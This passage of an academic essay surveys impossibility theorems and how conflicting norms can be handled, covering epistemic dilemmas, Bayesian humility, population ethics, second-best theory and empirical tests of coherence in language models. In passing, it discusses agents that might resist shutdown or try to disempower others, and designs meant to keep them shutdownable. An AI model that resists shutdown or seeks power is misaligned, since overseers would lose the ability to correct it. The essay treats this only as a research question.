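This may work for Mary, but it fails for conflicts that follow from logic alone. Williams was writing about conflicts that arise from circumstances. If the gym had been next to the airport, Mary could have kept both promises. He set aside principles that nobody could follow together in any possible world, and doubted that they raised interesting questions of their own. Beirlaen keeps the usual rule that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever logically follows from it. If A and B are logically incompatible, this rule and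 restricted agglomeration together produce absurd duties:

1. Let C be anything compatible with B, such as believing that the Moon is made of cheese.
2. The agent ought to meet A. Anyone who meets A also meets "A or C", so the agent ought to meet "A or C".
3. The agent ought to meet B. It is possible to meet B and "A or C" together, by meeting B and C, so the agent ought to do that.
4. Since B rules out A, it follows that the agent ought to meet C, and so ought to believe that the Moon is made of cheese.

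The last step doesn't apply to Mary, because only the distance prevents her from keeping both promises. Logicians such as John Horty and Lou Goble have built systems that allow conflicting duties, but such systems have to restrict some rule of the standard logic of duty. According to Hughes, in *Epistemic Dilemmas*, Goble extends duties to their logical consequences only when the original act is permitted.

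Hughes also doubts agglomeration because of a puzzle about belief. Suppose you publish a million of your beliefs in a book, and expert fact-checkers tell you that exactly one is wrong. It can be rational to keep each belief, but not to believe that they are all true. This is weaker evidence against agglomeration than it looks, because agglomeration implies only that you should hold all million beliefs, which you already do. To get the absurd result that you should believe they are all true, we also have to assume that someone who holds many beliefs must believe the single statement that joins them.

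Many conflicts in alignment theory are more like Mary's than like a logical contradiction. Counterfactual mugging is a problem only for agents that may meet a predictor like Omega, and majority voting meets Arrow's other conditions when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. In 1980 Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can always obey all of them. By this test, an agent's principles can be consistent even if the agent can't follow them all in the actual world.

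### Ideals and obligations

Some good evidence supports the third premise. In an example Hughes adapts from the philosopher Peter Graham, you would have a duty to end all suffering if you could do it by snapping your fingers. You can't, so you have no such duty. Similarly, nobody seems to have a duty to believe every logical consequence of what they know, although someone who could see all those consequences at a glance might. The obvious explanation for both cases is that "ought" implies "can".

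But we also call people irrational when they can't do any better. Someone may be so paranoid that they see every event as part of a plot against them. Their beliefs are irrational even if they can't think any other way.

These examples involve both obligations, which we might blame someone for breaking, and ideals, which we use to evaluate beliefs or agents whether or not anyone could reach them. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, compares ideals to efficiency in cars. No car can be perfectly efficient, but a more efficient car is better if other things are equal. "Ought implies can" is plausible for obligations, but there is little reason to apply it to ideals. If the conditions in a theorem are ideals, we can keep them all even though the theorem proves that nobody can meet them together.

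The philosopher Declan Smithies disagrees, arguing that it is always valuable to be rational, that nothing in a logically impossible situation has any value, and that rationality therefore can't demand the impossible. Christensen replied that more happiness is better than less even if there is no greatest possible amount. Hughes suspects that this reply misses Smithies's point, but sees no reason to grant that impossible situations have no value. For example, health and the pleasure of a harmful drug are both good, and having both might be better still, even if that would require both taking the drug and not taking it, which is impossible.

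### Doubting a correct proof

Christensen's main example is a conflict that more computing power would not remove. Suppose you prove a theorem of logic, T, and check the proof several times. A trusted colleague then tells you that someone has been putting a drug in people's coffee, including yours. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99 percent of people, and most of them notice nothing except sweaty palms. Your palms are sweaty. In fact, you are among the 1 percent who are immune, and your proof is correct.

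Let M be the statement that a mistake in your thinking has led you to believe T when it is false. M implies that T is false, so if you give M a probability of 20 percent, your probability for T should be at most 80 percent. But coherence requires you to be certain of T, because it is a truth of logic. Christensen describes this as a conflict between three ideals:

- *Logic.* Your beliefs should be coherent.
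- *Evidence.* Your beliefs, at least about matters that logic doesn't settle, should fit your evidence. This includes beliefs about how reliable your thinking is.
- *Integration.* Your confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable you think the reasoning behind it is.

Christensen thinks it would be irrational even for someone immune to the drug to dismiss the warning on the grounds that their proof of T also proves that M is false, since people affected by the drug feel just as sure of their proofs. He does accept that someone with a correct proof is in a better position than someone with a bad one.

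A perfect reasoner would have a milder version of the same problem. However long it has gone without an error, its record can't rule out an error in the next minute. Suppose it has only moderate confidence in its ability to recognize theorems, but is certain of each of the 10,000 theorems it has accepted. It could then conclude that it has been right 10,000 times in a row, and so must be extraordinarily reliable or lucky. This is like checking a fuel gauge against the fuel in the tank when the gauge is your only evidence of how much there is.

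Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1987 that an ideal agent would be certain of its own coherence. Otherwise a bookmaker could sell it a bet that pays out only if it is incoherent, and it would lose what it paid. Christensen answers that this isn't a real Dutch book, because logic alone doesn't guarantee the loss; the bookmaker wins by knowing a fact about the agent that the agent isn't sure of.

Christensen keeps all three ideals and compares them to simplicity and fit with the data, which scientists value in a theory even when they have to trade one for the other. He still thinks more coherent beliefs are better, other things being equal. But after the warning, becoming certain of T would make your beliefs less rational overall.

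This view causes trouble for Bayesian updating. A coherent prior gives T a probability of 1 whatever evidence we add, so it can't represent the effect of the drug. If we instead treat T as an ordinary uncertain claim, with an apparent proof as evidence, then a good reasoner and a bad one would be equally rational when their proofs seemed equally convincing to them, which Christensen finds implausible. Logical induction doesn't solve the problem either, since it assumes that the theorem prover never makes a mistake.

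### Are there epistemic dilemmas?

Philosophers use the term "epistemic dilemma" for a situation in which every option violates some norm of belief. Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, gives the example of Aisha, a pilot who correctly deduces a conclusion from two things her co-pilot has told her. Her instruments then show that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her reasoning without her noticing. If she loses confidence in the conclusion but still trusts the two premises, her beliefs violate logic. If she stays confident, she ignores strong evidence that her thinking is unreliable. In Williamson's more ordinary case, from *Epistemological Ambivalence*, distinguished colleagues tell a mathematician that her valid proof contains a subtle fallacy.

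Christensen thinks losing confidence is Aisha's best option, but that something is still wrong with her beliefs if she takes it. Some philosophers wouldn't call this a dilemma, because one option is better than the other. Hughes regards that as a disagreement about words.

Other philosophers deny that both norms apply. Dogmatists, as Hughes calls them, think Aisha should ignore the warning. But if she may do that, it's hard to see why she shouldn't also conclude that thin air doesn't affect her. Defeatists, as he calls them, think she should follow the warning and that the logical norm then no longer applies to her. This implies that someone with strong enough evidence that a fallacy is valid can be perfectly rational in committing it. Defeatists also have trouble with evidence against their own rule. If an expert persuades you that warnings about your reasoning don't matter, following the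 rule requires you to abandon it.

One can also assign the two norms to different standards. Smithies thinks Aisha should stay confident by the standard of ideal rationality and lose confidence by a non-ideal one. Alex Worsnip separates what the evidence supports from rationality, which for him requires only that a person's beliefs fit together. Christensen objects that someone who thinks giant lizards run the world could then count as perfectly rational, provided they also thought the evidence supported it. On both proposals, Aisha falls short of one standard whatever she does.

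Some philosophers accept the conflict but try to give the agent a single answer. Field holds that rationality sometimes requires us to be incoherent. In *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, Knoks replaces strict requirements with rules that allow exceptions. *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* accepts that norms of belief often conflict, but argues that one of them nearly always takes priority.

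Christensen has a good reason to insist that Aisha's best option is still flawed. Her premises imply her conclusion, whatever the state of her brain. But this shows only that she falls short of an ideal. The claim that she has two obligations and must break one of them is much stronger and harder to defend.

### Is computability part of the ideal?

The Sorter argument proves that no program can be fully coherent about arithmetic. On one view, this isn't a conflict between ideals, because being a program is a fact about an agent and not a norm of reason. On this view, the theorem shows only that programs fall short of the ideal, as people do. Schwarz writes that an ideally rational agent already knows whatever follows from what it knows, so it never needs to reason to learn more. He calls reasoning "a sign of cognitive imperfection". Christensen adds that if we define perfection by what humans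 can achieve, we can't use it to judge how well humans think.

The opposing view is that a limited agent needs its own standards, because moving closer to an ideal it can't reach may make it worse. Economists study similar cases under the name "theory of the second best". In the earlier example of the tower of 3s, full coherence allows only 0 or 1 as the probability that the first digit is a 1. If the tower is like a typical power of 3, a reasoner who answers 0.301 has an expected squared error of 0.301 × 0.699, or about 0.21. Answering 0 to look more like the ideal raises the expected error to about 0.30, and answering 1 raises it to about 0.70.

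Miriam Schoenfield makes a related distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to try to follow. "Believe whatever your proof really supports" is an excellent plan for anyone who succeeds in following it, but a bad plan to try to follow after drinking the coffee, because people with faulty proofs will think they are succeeding. Standards based on the best plan to try to follow risk turning into practical advice. Sophie Horowitz points out that "have a sandwich before engaging in difficult reasoning" could then count as a norm of rationality.

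The second view is more useful for judging the agents we build. The ideal explains why the reasoner should abandon 0.301 if it calculates the digit. But it doesn't explain why 0.301 is a better answer than 0.9 in the meantime, and every real machine will face questions it has no time to settle. A standard for such machines has to account for their limits, as logical induction does by including only efficient traders.

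### Certain of reaching the truth

A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1953 can be read in many ways. Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and wants to know whether some hypothesis H about the whole sequence is true. If its prior is countably additive and it uses Bayesian updating, it is certain in advance that its probability for H will tend to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false. So it can't be humble, in the sense of giving some positive probability to never converging to the truth.

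Belot (2013) treats this as a fault in Bayesianism in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). In one of his problems, an agent sees the binary digits of a number one by one and has to judge whether the number is rational, that is, whether its digits eventually repeat in a cycle. Suppose the agent is open-minded, meaning that whatever it has seen, some further digits would raise its probability for "rational" above 1/2 and others would lower it below 1/2. If two players take turns adding as many digits as they like, the second can keep moving the agent's probability back and forth across 1/2 whatever the first does, so the probability never settles.

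Mathematicians call a property of sequences typical if the second player can always force it in this game. In this sense the agent typically fails, but it assigns probability 0 to failure. It is just as confident of success when estimating the bias of a coin, where Bayesians with reasonable priors are practically guaranteed to succeed.

But typical sequences needn't be probable. The second player can also add longer and longer runs of heads and tails, so that the share of heads never settles. A typical sequence of coin tosses therefore has no long-run frequency of heads, yet someone who is sure that the frequency for a fair coin will approach one half is hardly arrogant. Belot's argument needs a further reason to assign typical failures a positive probability.

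Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that Bayesians can be humble if they drop countable additivity. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (Lin 2025) gives an example. A scientist gives a probability of 1/2 to all ravens being black and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the possible positions of the first non-black raven, as in de Finetti's lottery. Any finite number of positions has a total probability of 0, so even after she sees a million black ravens, her probability that all ravens are black is still 1/2. She knows in advance that she will never find out if all ravens are black, so she gives herself a 1/2 chance of never learning the truth.

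*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) shows that this remedy can leave some humble agents certain of something false, rather than merely undecided. Suppose a machine tosses one coin for a while and then switches permanently to another. One coin lands heads two thirds of the time and the other one third, but the agent doesn't know which comes first. If it treats the time of the switch as a fair lottery, it is always sure that the switch is still to come, because only finitely many tosses have gone by. Say that the machine starts with the coin that favours heads and switches after 100 tosses. As tails pile up, the agent becomes certain of two false things: that the machine started with the coin that favours tails, and that it has yet to switch to the other.

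Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proposed a class of finitely additive priors as "reasonably modest". Gong and colleagues prove that these priors also lead to certainty in falsehoods for some hypotheses. An agent can't tell this certainty from certainty that tracks the truth, and it acts the same way on both, even if it had thought failure was likely. Gong and colleagues conclude that such agents aren't modest in any ordinary sense. This is a strong reply to Elga, since someone who wants humility presumably wants an agent to act more cautiously when it may be wrong.

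Simon Huttegger kept countable additivity and argued in 2015 that we should interpret the theorem in terms of a large but finite number of observations. Doob's result implies, for example, that there is some number of observations after which the agent expects, with 99 percent confidence, its probability for H to be within 0.01 of the truth. This reading leaves room for failure and sounds much less arrogant. But the number depends on the prior, so an agent with a bad prior may be far too optimistic about how soon it will learn the truth.

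Traditional Bayesians derive convergence from countable additivity and other axioms, whereas Lin takes convergence as a basic norm and uses it to decide which priors are acceptable. In the raven example, the scientist's probability for the correct answer should tend to 1 in every possible world that her background assumptions allow, so she may not spread her probability evenly. Suppose she instead gives 1/2 to all ravens being black, 1/4 to the first non-black raven being the first she observes, 1/8 to its being the second, and so on. Ten black ravens then raise her probability that all ravens are black to 1024/1025. Rudolf Carnap had complained that norms about the long run place no limits on what we believe now. Lin answers that they do when we combine them with Bayesian updating, because they rule out some priors.

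However, Lin's norm can't hold everywhere in this form. Belot shows that in the problem about rational numbers, every Bayesian agent fails to converge for infinitely many sequences. Someone who starts from convergence must either require less of agents in that problem or treat convergence in every possible world as an ideal that no agent can reach.

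## How to decide which condition gives way

Anyone who decides that a condition must be dropped still needs a way to choose which one. Lin started from the norm he considered most basic, convergence to the truth, and used it to reject some priors. This argument won't persuade people who trust a different norm more. Researchers have tried several other procedures, and each requires information that the theorem doesn't provide.

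### Looking for premises outside the list

A natural first step is to check the proof for assumptions that aren't among the listed conditions. Eisenstat's untrollable prior depended on noticing one about what counts as evidence. In population ethics, which compares possible populations of different sizes, philosophers questioned a background assumption behind a well-known set of theorems, and another philosopher then proved similar theorems without that assumption.

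The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved six impossibility theorems about populations. They use the idea of welfare, which is how good a life is for the person living it. The simplest of them has three conditions:

- *Egalitarian dominance.* Take two populations of the same size. If everyone in the first is equally well off, and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- *Quantity.* For any group of equally well-off people, some larger group with slightly lower welfare is at least as good, provided its members' lives are still worth living.
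- *Quality.* Some group of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any group, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

The conflict appears on a scale of welfare from 1 to 100, with only a slight difference between neighbouring levels. Lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living, and lives at level 100 are excellent. The argument starts with the excellent group that Quality describes. By Quantity, some larger group at level 99 is at least as good, some still larger group at level 98 is at least as good as that, and so on down to level 2. Raising everyone in the last group to level 3 is an improvement by egalitarian dominance, so the group at level 3 is better than the excellent group. But Quality rules this out, because lives at level 3 are barely worth living.

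People who reject Quality have to accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Some philosophers do accept it.

The proof also assumes that a finite number of slight steps leads from an excellent life to one barely worth living. Arrhenius states this assumption separately from the conditions, and Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson questioned it, as Thornley explains in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*. Its role is easy to miss because the formal version of Quantity refers to "the next level down", while the informal version refers to "slightly lower welfare". These mean the same thing only if every step between neighbouring levels is slight.

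An example by Roger Crisp makes the assumption look doubtful. A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster, which consists of mild pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people think it would never become as good as Haydn's.

A lexical view of welfare fits this intuition. It gives each life one score for higher goods, such as love and meaning, and another for lower goods, such as mild pleasure. It compares the higher scores first and uses the lower scores only to break ties. To compare populations, we add up each score separately. If slight differences in welfare involve only lower goods, this view meets all three of Arrhenius's conditions. A larger group can make up for a slight loss of pleasure, and a single life like Haydn's outweighs any number of oysters.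 The argument from level 100 to level 2 fails because no slight step takes away love or meaning.

Thornley accepts that this view escapes the original theorem, but argues that it doesn't help with real decisions, because their outcomes are uncertain. He replaces the slight drop in welfare with a slight increase in the risk of a larger drop. In his version of Quantity, adding enough people at a lower positive level can always make up for some tiny increase in the risk that a group falls to that level. The increase could be as small as 10^(−100). If someone had tossed a coin with this chance of landing heads a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of at least one head would still be below 10^(−73).

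After 10^100 such increases, however, the drop is certain. By transitivity, enough extra people can make up for the whole drop, even if it takes away everything that made Haydn's life better than the oyster's, so the contradiction returns. Thornley repairs Arrhenius's other five theorems in a similar way. A defender of the lexical view can still reject the new condition, but must then hold that no number of extra happy oysters could justify adding 10^(−100) to the risk that one person's life lacks love and meaning.

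The audit in this exchange showed that the first theorem proved less than it had seemed to, and the second theorem showed what we would have to accept to avoid the first one's conclusion. But a premise isn't false just because it was left off the list. Love and autonomy seem to come in degrees, which is a reason to think that slight steps do connect the two kinds of life. Defenders of lexical views answer that we don't know enough about what makes a life good to be sure.

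### Spreading doubt over the conditions

People who can't decide which premise is false can divide their doubt among them. If at least one premise must be false, the probabilities that each is false have to add up to at least 1. Arrhenius's simplest theorem has five premises: the three conditions, transitivity and the slight steps. So nobody can coherently be more than 80 percent sure of all five. Someone who gives the slight steps a 40 percent chance of being false can be 85 percent sure of each of the others. Thornley's version removes that option. Anyone who is 85 percent sure of transitivity and of each of its three conditions is incoherent, because four doubts of 15 percent add up to only 60 percent. (This takes for granted that we can compare risky prospects at all.)

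Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proposed building such doubt into systems that affect who lives and how well, such as software that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time. He thought it would be irresponsible for designers to decide which condition gives way while people disagree so much about it. Compromises between goals don't solve the problem. For example, a fixed exchange rate between total and average wellbeing might look sensible for today's population, but in a much larger population the total would far outweigh the average. Learning the goals from human feedback doesn't help either if the result is still one complete ordering. Eckersley concluded that high-stakes systems should not have a single utility function.

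He considered two alternatives and proved a limit on each. One is an ordering that leaves some comparisons open. Suppose the conditions in a theorem require X to be better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. At least two of these comparisons have to stay open, because if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, transitivity makes X better than Z, which contradicts the third requirement.

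The other option is to assign probabilities to several complete orderings. Each ordering violates at least one requirement, so in a cycle of n requirements, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. An even split between the orderings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y reaches this minimum, because each of the three requirements is violated with probability 1/3. These orderings follow the same pattern as Ana, Bob and Carla's rankings of the colours.

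The main objection is that this postpones the choice until the system has to act. Suppose X, Y and Z are three ways of spending a hospital budget that must be spent today. Whichever option the system chooses, one of the requirements implies that another would have been better. The system can ask a person, but the person faces the same three requirements. Eckersley admits that knowing how to act is the greatest difficulty with orderings that leave comparisons open. He lists several responses, including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and looking for a better option, but says none is ideal.

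If the system has probabilities over the orderings, it can draw at random from the options that are likely enough to be best. Eckersley defends this on the grounds that the system's violations of the conditions then won't systematically favour some goals over others. That is an advantage across many decisions, but designers who choose the random draw have still decided how the conditions give way. If they instead assign utilities under each ordering and have the system maximize the average, they have built a single utility function again, and the original theorem applies to it.

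Eckersley had another reason to want uncertain goals. He conjectured, but didn't prove, that powerful agents whose goals are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain goals won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of goals.

### The price of a violation

We can also compare conditions by how much of each we would have to give up. Sometimes the amount is tiny. "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (Christiano et al.) shows that a reasoner can't know its own probabilities exactly but can know them to within any margin of error greater than zero. In other cases, a modest concession achieves little. For example, requiring transitivity only for strict preferences avoids the dictator in Arrow's theorem but leaves some voters with a veto.

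*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes an exact measure of how incoherent a set of probabilities is, based on the size of the best Dutch book, meaning the largest sure profit per dollar of bets. Suppose someone gives both A and not-A a probability of 0.6. A bookmaker can sell them a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.20 and will have to pay back exactly $1. The sure profit is 20 cents on $2 of bets, or 0.1 per dollar. This is also the smallest change that restores coherence, since lowering both probabilities by 0.1 makes them add up to 1. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that the largest sure profit per dollar always equals the smallest change needed, if we measure a change by the largest shift in any one probability.

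Such a measure lets us compare violations of the same condition, but it doesn't settle how to compare a violation of coherence with, say, a violation of the requirement that an agent allow shutdown. A small violation can also do a lot of harm, depending on what else has gone wrong.

### When meeting more conditions makes things worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of the second best. It shows that when one condition for an ideal outcome fails, meeting the remaining conditions may no longer be best.

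Suppose buyers want 10 − p units of a product when its price is p dollars. Each unit costs $2 to make and causes $4 of pollution damage. The ideal market has competition, which pushes the price down to the sellers' costs, and a pollution tax of $4 a unit. The price is then $6, and buyers take 4 units. Those units are worth $32 to them and cost $24 including the damage, so society gains $8. The table gives society's gain in all four cases.

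| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| One seller | $8 | $6 |
| Competition | $0 | $8 |

Without the tax, a single seller makes the most money by charging $6, which happens to be the ideal price. Breaking up the monopoly or introducing the tax would each make things worse if done alone. If the government only breaks up the monopoly, the price falls to $2, buyers take 8 units, and the damage cancels the whole gain. If it only introduces the tax, the seller raises the price to $8 and sells too little.

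If two or more conditions fail, fixing one may not help, and breaking another might. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* describes this general pattern but also criticizes the theory, comparing its use in policy analysis to filling "imaginary economic boxes". Applying the theory does require knowing how the failures interact, and we could calculate this in the example only because we had made up the numbers.

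*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theory's mathematics doesn't depend on its economic interpretation and also applies when we choose abstract principles. The shutdown problem is an example. Thornley's neutral agent violates one of the conditions of expected utility theory and lets people switch it off, even if training has given it the wrong goal. An agent with the wrong goal could be more dangerous if it met that condition, because it might then resist shutdown.

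Getting closer to an ideal can be worthwhile, but it isn't always. Schwarz discusses a feature whose ideal value is out of reach because only values below 6 are possible, and the best of these may be 2 rather than one close to 6. But he finds it plausible that the state closest to the ideal is the best one if we describe states by features that are good in themselves, and if more of each feature is always better. Competition isn't such a feature, because in this example it matters only through its effect on society's gain. Designers should therefore ask which conditions matter in themselves and which matter only in combination with others before they try to meet as many as possible.

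According to the review *Settling the Unsettled*, Julia Staffel holds that rationality comes in degrees and that thinkers who can't be ideal should try to approximate the ideal. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), she argues that, with a suitable measure of distance, reducing incoherence makes beliefs more accurate in every possible world. For example, if someone gives both A and not-A a probability of 0.6, their squared errors add up to 0.52 whether A is true or false. If they lower both probabilities to 0.5, the total falls to 0.50 in either case.

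The direction of the change matters, though. Moving to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for not-A also restores coherence, but if A is false the total error rises to 0.72. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek summarizes the result as showing that some way of moving towards coherence is sure to help, and argues that Staffel's strategy needs a small change.

In mathematics, a thinker may be unable to tell whether raising or lowering a probability would make it more accurate. *Settling the Unsettled* gives the example of people who assign an unproved theorem a probability of 0.5. Full coherence requires 1, so raising the probability would make them more accurate. But they don't know that the statement is a theorem, and if it were false, they should lower the probability instead.

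### Turning the theorem into a design rule

Engineers may prefer to use a theorem to decide what to build. Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, presents sixteen limits on AI systems as specifications, each with a boundary that engineers can compute, a penalty for crossing it and a rule for designing around it. For example, Guo argues that no single score can diagnose a system that finds documents and answers a question in several stages, so engineers need at least as many independent measures as there are stages.

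This approach works well when the rule gives people what they wanted from the condition. People wanted a single score so that they could find out what had gone wrong, and they can do that with several scores. But the thesis that "every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule" goes further. We could turn Arrhenius's theorem into a rule too, by telling designers to give up Quality. A planner that followed this rule would prefer a vast population with barely tolerable lives to a smaller one with excellent lives, and the loss would be just as great if we called the rule a specification.

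A useful test is whether the new design still provides what the condition was for. A time limit on update checks passes this test if late answers are useless, but not if the designers also care what the system does after the limit.

Rules for separate limits may also be hard to combine. Guo groups the specifications into four areas. Of the six pairs of areas, Guo proves a combined result for one, reports an obstruction for another and leaves the other four open.

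Brcic and Yampolskiy propose, more cautiously, treating impossibility theorems as constraints that narrow a search "without committing to one option". If three conditions conflict but any two are compatible, researchers can keep working on all three pairs until they have a reason to prefer one. Researchers in social choice theory have already proposed automated searches for impossibility theorems based on this idea.

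Brcic and Yampolskiy also sort theorems by the kind of limit involved, which can sometimes suggest what to give up. They put the theorems of Gödel and Löb under deduction and conclude that such results rule out 100 percent guarantees of security, so in those cases it makes sense to give up certainty. They classify Arrow's theorem and the theorems about populations as trade-offs, which doesn't suggest what to give up. Keeping every option open is reasonable during research, but a finished system will meet some conditions and violate others.

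### Do language models have coherent preferences?

If designers don't choose which condition a system will violate, its training may determine which one. Researchers can't predict the result from a theorem, so they have started to measure it.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Larger models' choices also fit a single utility scale better, and the utilities they assigned to gambles were closer to the average utility of the possible results. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

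Mazeika and colleagues' results seem to support the prediction that capable agents will end up with complete, transitive preferences, but the evidence on completeness is weak. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't report that they had no preference. The study measured completeness by how consistently a model made the same choice. This can't distinguish a preference gap from exact equality, whereas a test that slightly improves one option can.

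Models also tend to fill in gaps in preferences described to them. In one test from *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models were given descriptions that did not determine which of two bundles was better. They almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they were always right when the description did determine the answer.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a more demanding test of coherence. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. A model that chooses A over B should choose a better version of A over B at least as often. The researchers compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and measured the share of cases in which a model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. That share averaged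 59.5 percent across 16 model configurations and ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 percent.

This test is very strict, since a drop from ten choices to nine counts as a failure. A curve that never fell still fitted most of the results closely. When the models compared two versions of the same statement, they chose the better one about 97 percent of the time. The two studies are compatible because models seem to have a rough ordering that often fails for small differences.

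They disagree more about scale. Without reasoning, the smallest, middle and largest versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25, 54 and 41 percent of the time. Letting them reason first raised these rates to 58, 74 and 59 percent, so the smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from about 80 to 71 percent.

### One ranking or several?

An incoherent set of choices might still come from coherent parts, as can happen when people vote. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven models with downloadable weights. In one task, the models had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

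Random noise around a single ranking can produce reversals only within limits. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time. If each option has one underlying score plus independent noise, the model must choose A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain. A mixture of several rankings, with the model drawing one for each answer, often predicted new choices better than a single noisy ranking did.

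Chawla and colleagues compare such a model to a parliament of perspectives. If they are right, transitivity fails for the same reason as in Condorcet's cycles, and averaging a model's answers can hide real differences between them. But the method also found nearly five rankings in OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two US cities had more people, a question with only one correct ranking, so the mixture need not consist of competing values. Comparisons along several dimensions, or noise that isn't independent, can also produce cycles.

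Numerical answers raise a similar problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' estimates of how much a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $20 for one item and $12 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $8 to exchange the second for the first. The researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize such answers.

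Even coherent choices may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to some of a model's choices and found, much as Mazeika and colleagues had, that these predicted its other choices, with 94 percent accuracy. They then told seven models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better work 77 percent of the time.

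This weakens the case for inferring coherent goals from coherent answers. But writing quality is only one kind of behaviour, and the same models did write worse when the prize would go to a harmful cause.

### Are their probabilities coherent?

The Dutch-book measure lets researchers check a model's probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. Someone who bet $1 on each narrow range and $1 against the wide one would be sure to gain about 3 cents, or $0.011 per dollar bet.

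Across the 100 cases, the average sure profit ranged from 0.002 per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less between models. In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depended heavily on the form of the question. Irrelevant details could make its incoherence about ten times as large, while asking about all 14 ranges and combinations of ranges at once almost eliminated it.

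An exact standard would have hidden these differences. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) counted a model's estimated beliefs as exactly coherent only if they met four requirements at once. No model did this more than 0.206 percent of the time in any subject area, and we can't tell from rates that low which models are nearly coherent.

No impossibility theorem explains the failures on stock returns, because there are only 14 events and a short calculation can make their probabilities coherent. In these results, as in the study by Ajayi and colleagues, models do much better when everything a condition connects is presented together than when it is split across separate questions. If this pattern continues, future models will probably be less coherent across conversations than within one.

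Training could change the pattern. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their test as a reward to train more coherent agents, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to leave smaller sure profits. Cullen and colleagues push in the other direction. To make agents shutdownable, they reward them for having no preference between lives of different lengths. Which conditions future models violate will therefore depend partly on what developers reward, which we can't learn by measuring current models.
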